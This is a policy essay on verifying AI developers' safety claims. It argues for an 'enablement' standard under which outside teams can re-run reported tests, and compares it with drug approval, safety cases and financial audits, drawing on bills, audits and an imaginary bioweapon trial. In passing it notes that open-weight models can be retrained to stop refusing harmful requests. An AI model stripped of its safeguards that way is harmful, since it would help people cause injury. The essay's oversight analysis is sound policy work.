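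A VoxEU article about this research recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For AI, a regulator could publish a table of models and standard safety questions, and write "no evidence published" wherever a developer hasn't answered.

### Making the claim compulsory

Governments could require developers to answer each of those questions before release. State laws already require summaries of risk assessments, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill that grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's draft, would add a similar national requirement. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's risks by the time of release, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Lori Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)). In November 2026, three other House members outlined a SAFE AI Act that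 would also make safety frameworks compulsory (Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

Research on cybersecurity gives some support for making disclosure mandatory. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that voluntary disclosures in that field are often incomplete, and that formal reporting rules can make them more specific. But some companies will still ignore a legal duty. The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. When enforcement began in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had found 39 summaries and estimated that another 20 models should have had one.

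A compulsory claim can also be empty. Brundage and colleagues point out that verification achieves little if a company claims only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system". The questions would have to be specific, such as how many of 1,000 listed requests the released version refused. Developers could answer "we didn't test this", which would at least be honest and public. If too many gave that answer, the government would have to make them run the test, which would go well beyond enablement.

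### Offering something in return

The closest thing to a patent bargain for AI is the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate. Suppose a doctor relies on an AI model that makes a mistake and a patient is hurt. Under the bill, the patient couldn't sue the developer over the mistake if the developer had met the bill's disclosure conditions and hadn't been reckless.

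The developer would have to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including its system prompt and the guidance given to human raters during training. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the model can fail. If it missed that deadline, it would lose its protection for any harm the delay caused.

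The model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so if every company disclosed little, a card with little detail would meet the requirement. An enablement standard would fix this by requiring enough detail to re-run the reported tests.

But this bargain would take away the injured patient's right to sue. A patent also burdens the public, though mostly through higher prices for a limited time. Immunity from lawsuits seems too much to give in exchange for a system card, even a very good one.

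A narrower protection would have smaller drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues describe arrangements that reduce the penalty for a company that finds its own violation through an audit, reports it promptly and fixes it. Under a similar rule, a developer that corrected a misreported refusal rate within 30 days could escape a fine, but anyone it had harmed could still sue. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that such protections could encourage early disclosure, because companies otherwise have strong reasons to suppress bad news. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) likewise expects developers to be reluctant to share stress tests that reveal weak safeguards, which are probably the results outsiders most need.

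Making the evidence a condition of government contracts wouldn't take away anybody's right to sue, but it would influence only companies that want to sell to the government.

### Small companies and open models

Good evidence costs about the same regardless of the company's size. If supporting one claim cost $100,000, a startup with $1 million in revenue would spend 10% of it, while a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.0002%. Nobody seems to have estimated what an enablement rule for AI would cost.

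The FRONTIER Act sets its requirements in tiers. It would require annual compliance audits only of developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a company that has raised billions but sells nothing would avoid them. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* describes the same gap in the earlier draft, citing Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence as an example.

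Under an enablement rule, a small developer could keep its costs down by claiming less. If it ran a public benchmark and claimed only the score, it would need to publish little more than its settings, scoring method and model version.

Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, could easily follow part of the rule. Outsiders can keep the exact version that the developer tested, so the developer doesn't have to keep it running. But outsiders can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so the developer could make claims only about the version it released. A company that modifies the model and sells it should have to support its own claims.

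Open models would probably attract more successful challenges, because researchers can attack a downloaded model as often as they like, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers can block them. A regulator that ranked developers by the number of successful challenges would therefore penalize them for releasing open models.

### Letting rivals copy a safeguard

Requiring developers to disclose enough for others to rebuild their safeguards could have large benefits. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a filter that reliably blocks questions about weapons, and five rivals would each have to spend the same to invent their own. A full description could save the rivals a combined $50 million at most, and might protect the users of companies that would never have built a filter themselves.

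The company that invented the filter gets none of that money and loses a selling point. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) traces this problem to the economist Kenneth Arrow. An inventor often has to reveal an idea to profit from it, but whoever sees the idea may take it. Patents solve the problem by letting the inventor forbid copying, but this works poorly for safeguards because the public wants every developer to use good ones. A government prize would reward the inventor without keeping the filter from anyone.

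Developers have some reason to share safeguards anyway, since an accident at one company can damage the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did to nuclear power. Auditors who work with several companies can also spread good practices without publishing them. It would therefore make sense to reward developers for describing their safeguards fully, and to require only that tests be re-run.

### Four ways to judge the same claim

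Suppose a developer claims that "ExampleModel 4.1 gives amateurs no serious help with making a biological weapon", based on the imaginary trial described earlier, in which 20 biology graduates used the model and none succeeded. An enablement rule would require the developer to let a qualified team repeat the trial, in confidence if necessary, and to narrow the claim to what a trial of 20 people can show. Regulators in other industries would treat the claim differently.

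| Standard | Who sees the evidence | What they decide | Can they stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enablement | Outsiders, or approved reviewers if it is dangerous | Whether others could repeat the trial, and how much of the claim it covers | No |
| Drug approval | A government regulator | Whether the product is safe and effective for a stated use | Yes |
| Safety case | A regulator or the company's own reviewers | Whether the argument shows that the system is acceptably safe | In some industries |
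| Financial audit | An independent firm | Whether the company's statements are fair and its internal controls work | No |

### Drug approval

American drug companies send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial plans before testing a new drug on people. They later submit the results, including data on individual patients. The FDA normally expects controlled trials.

An AI regulator working this way would ask for a second group of graduates who could search the web but not use the model. If nobody in either group succeeded, the task may have been too hard to show whether the model helps. An enablement requirement wouldn't reveal this flaw. The regulator would also know about every trial the developer had planned, so the developer couldn't run three and report only the best.

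The history of drug regulation also shows the danger of policing only what companies say. In 1937 a company sold the drug sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and the product killed over 100 people. The law didn't require safety tests. The FDA could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which meant it contained alcohol, when it had none. If the company had called it a "solution", it would have broken no law. After the disaster, companies had to get approval before selling a drug, as Brundage and colleagues recount.

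With drug approval, the public has to trust the regulator, because outsiders rarely see enough data to redo the analysis. An enablement requirement would let outsiders find mistakes the regulator had missed. Officials can also come to rely too heavily on the companies they oversee. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself, before two crashes killed 346 people.

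Slow review is the bigger obstacle for AI. The FDA aims to review a typical new drug in about ten months, and many AI models are out of date by then. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal for mandatory government testing before release, and noted that the testers couldn't block a model and that the developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. The tests would therefore matter only if the agency had enough staff to finish them on time.

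Congress has considered powers weaker than drug approval, which requires a company to prove its case before it sells a drug. In September 2026 senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer objected.

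### Safety cases

In a safety case for ExampleModel, the trial would be one piece of evidence in a longer argument. The developer might explain that it removed dangerous papers from the training data, that filters block most of the remaining questions, and that staff investigate users who keep asking. It would also have to explain why 20 graduates are a fair substitute for the people it is worried about. A safety case would therefore show any gap between the test and the conclusion, and cover protections that the trial never examined.

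Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that AI researchers use the name but leave out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model, and often amount to a statement that the developer looked for problems and didn't find any. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety.

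Feakins and colleagues also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. Enablement offers some protection against this, because a second team can repeat the developer's tests and find problems that someone reading only the safety case would miss. If the safety case relies on the graduates' trial and the second team gets five successes out of 20, that result would seriously weaken the argument, however well the developer wrote it.

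### Financial audits

An auditor would ask for a list of every trial the company had run, check that the graduates used the version it released, read some of their transcripts and interview the staff. This could uncover an unfavorable trial that the company had left out, which outsiders couldn't find by repeating the published one.

But an auditor can accurately confirm that a company followed a weak standard. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of the largest developers, and auditors must report whether each developer substantially complied with the state's AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law requires only a summary of risk assessments, so ExampleModel's developer could pass even if its trial was badly designed. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the very largest developers by having assessors judge whether their safety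 practices are adequate (Foundation for American Innovation).

Auditors can also fail. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Outsiders who could re-run a test would have some protection against a lenient auditor, because they could check the result themselves.

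### Replacing enablement or building it in

If a government could adopt only one of these standards for the most dangerous models, a compulsory audit against fixed safety standards would probably be the best choice. Developers couldn't avoid it by staying silent, and auditors could examine weapons tests that nobody should publish. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against outside standards for this reason. Drug-style approval would be safer still if officials could work fast enough, because it is the only one of the four standards that always keeps an unproven product off the market.

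The argument for an audit depends on finding enough good auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government would have to do it first. Until that market exists, outsiders who can repeat a refusal test can supplement the government's audits at little expense.

Enablement would also improve each of the other standards. A drug-style regulator could re-run some of the developer's tests instead of only reading about them. A developer could cite a result in a safety case only if a competent team could repeat it, and an auditor could refuse to sign a statement based on an unrepeatable test. For ExampleModel, the developer would publish the prompts and results of its ordinary refusal tests and give the auditor everything needed to repeat the weapons trial. The auditor could then have a second team repeat part of the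 trial and state publicly whether the results agreed.
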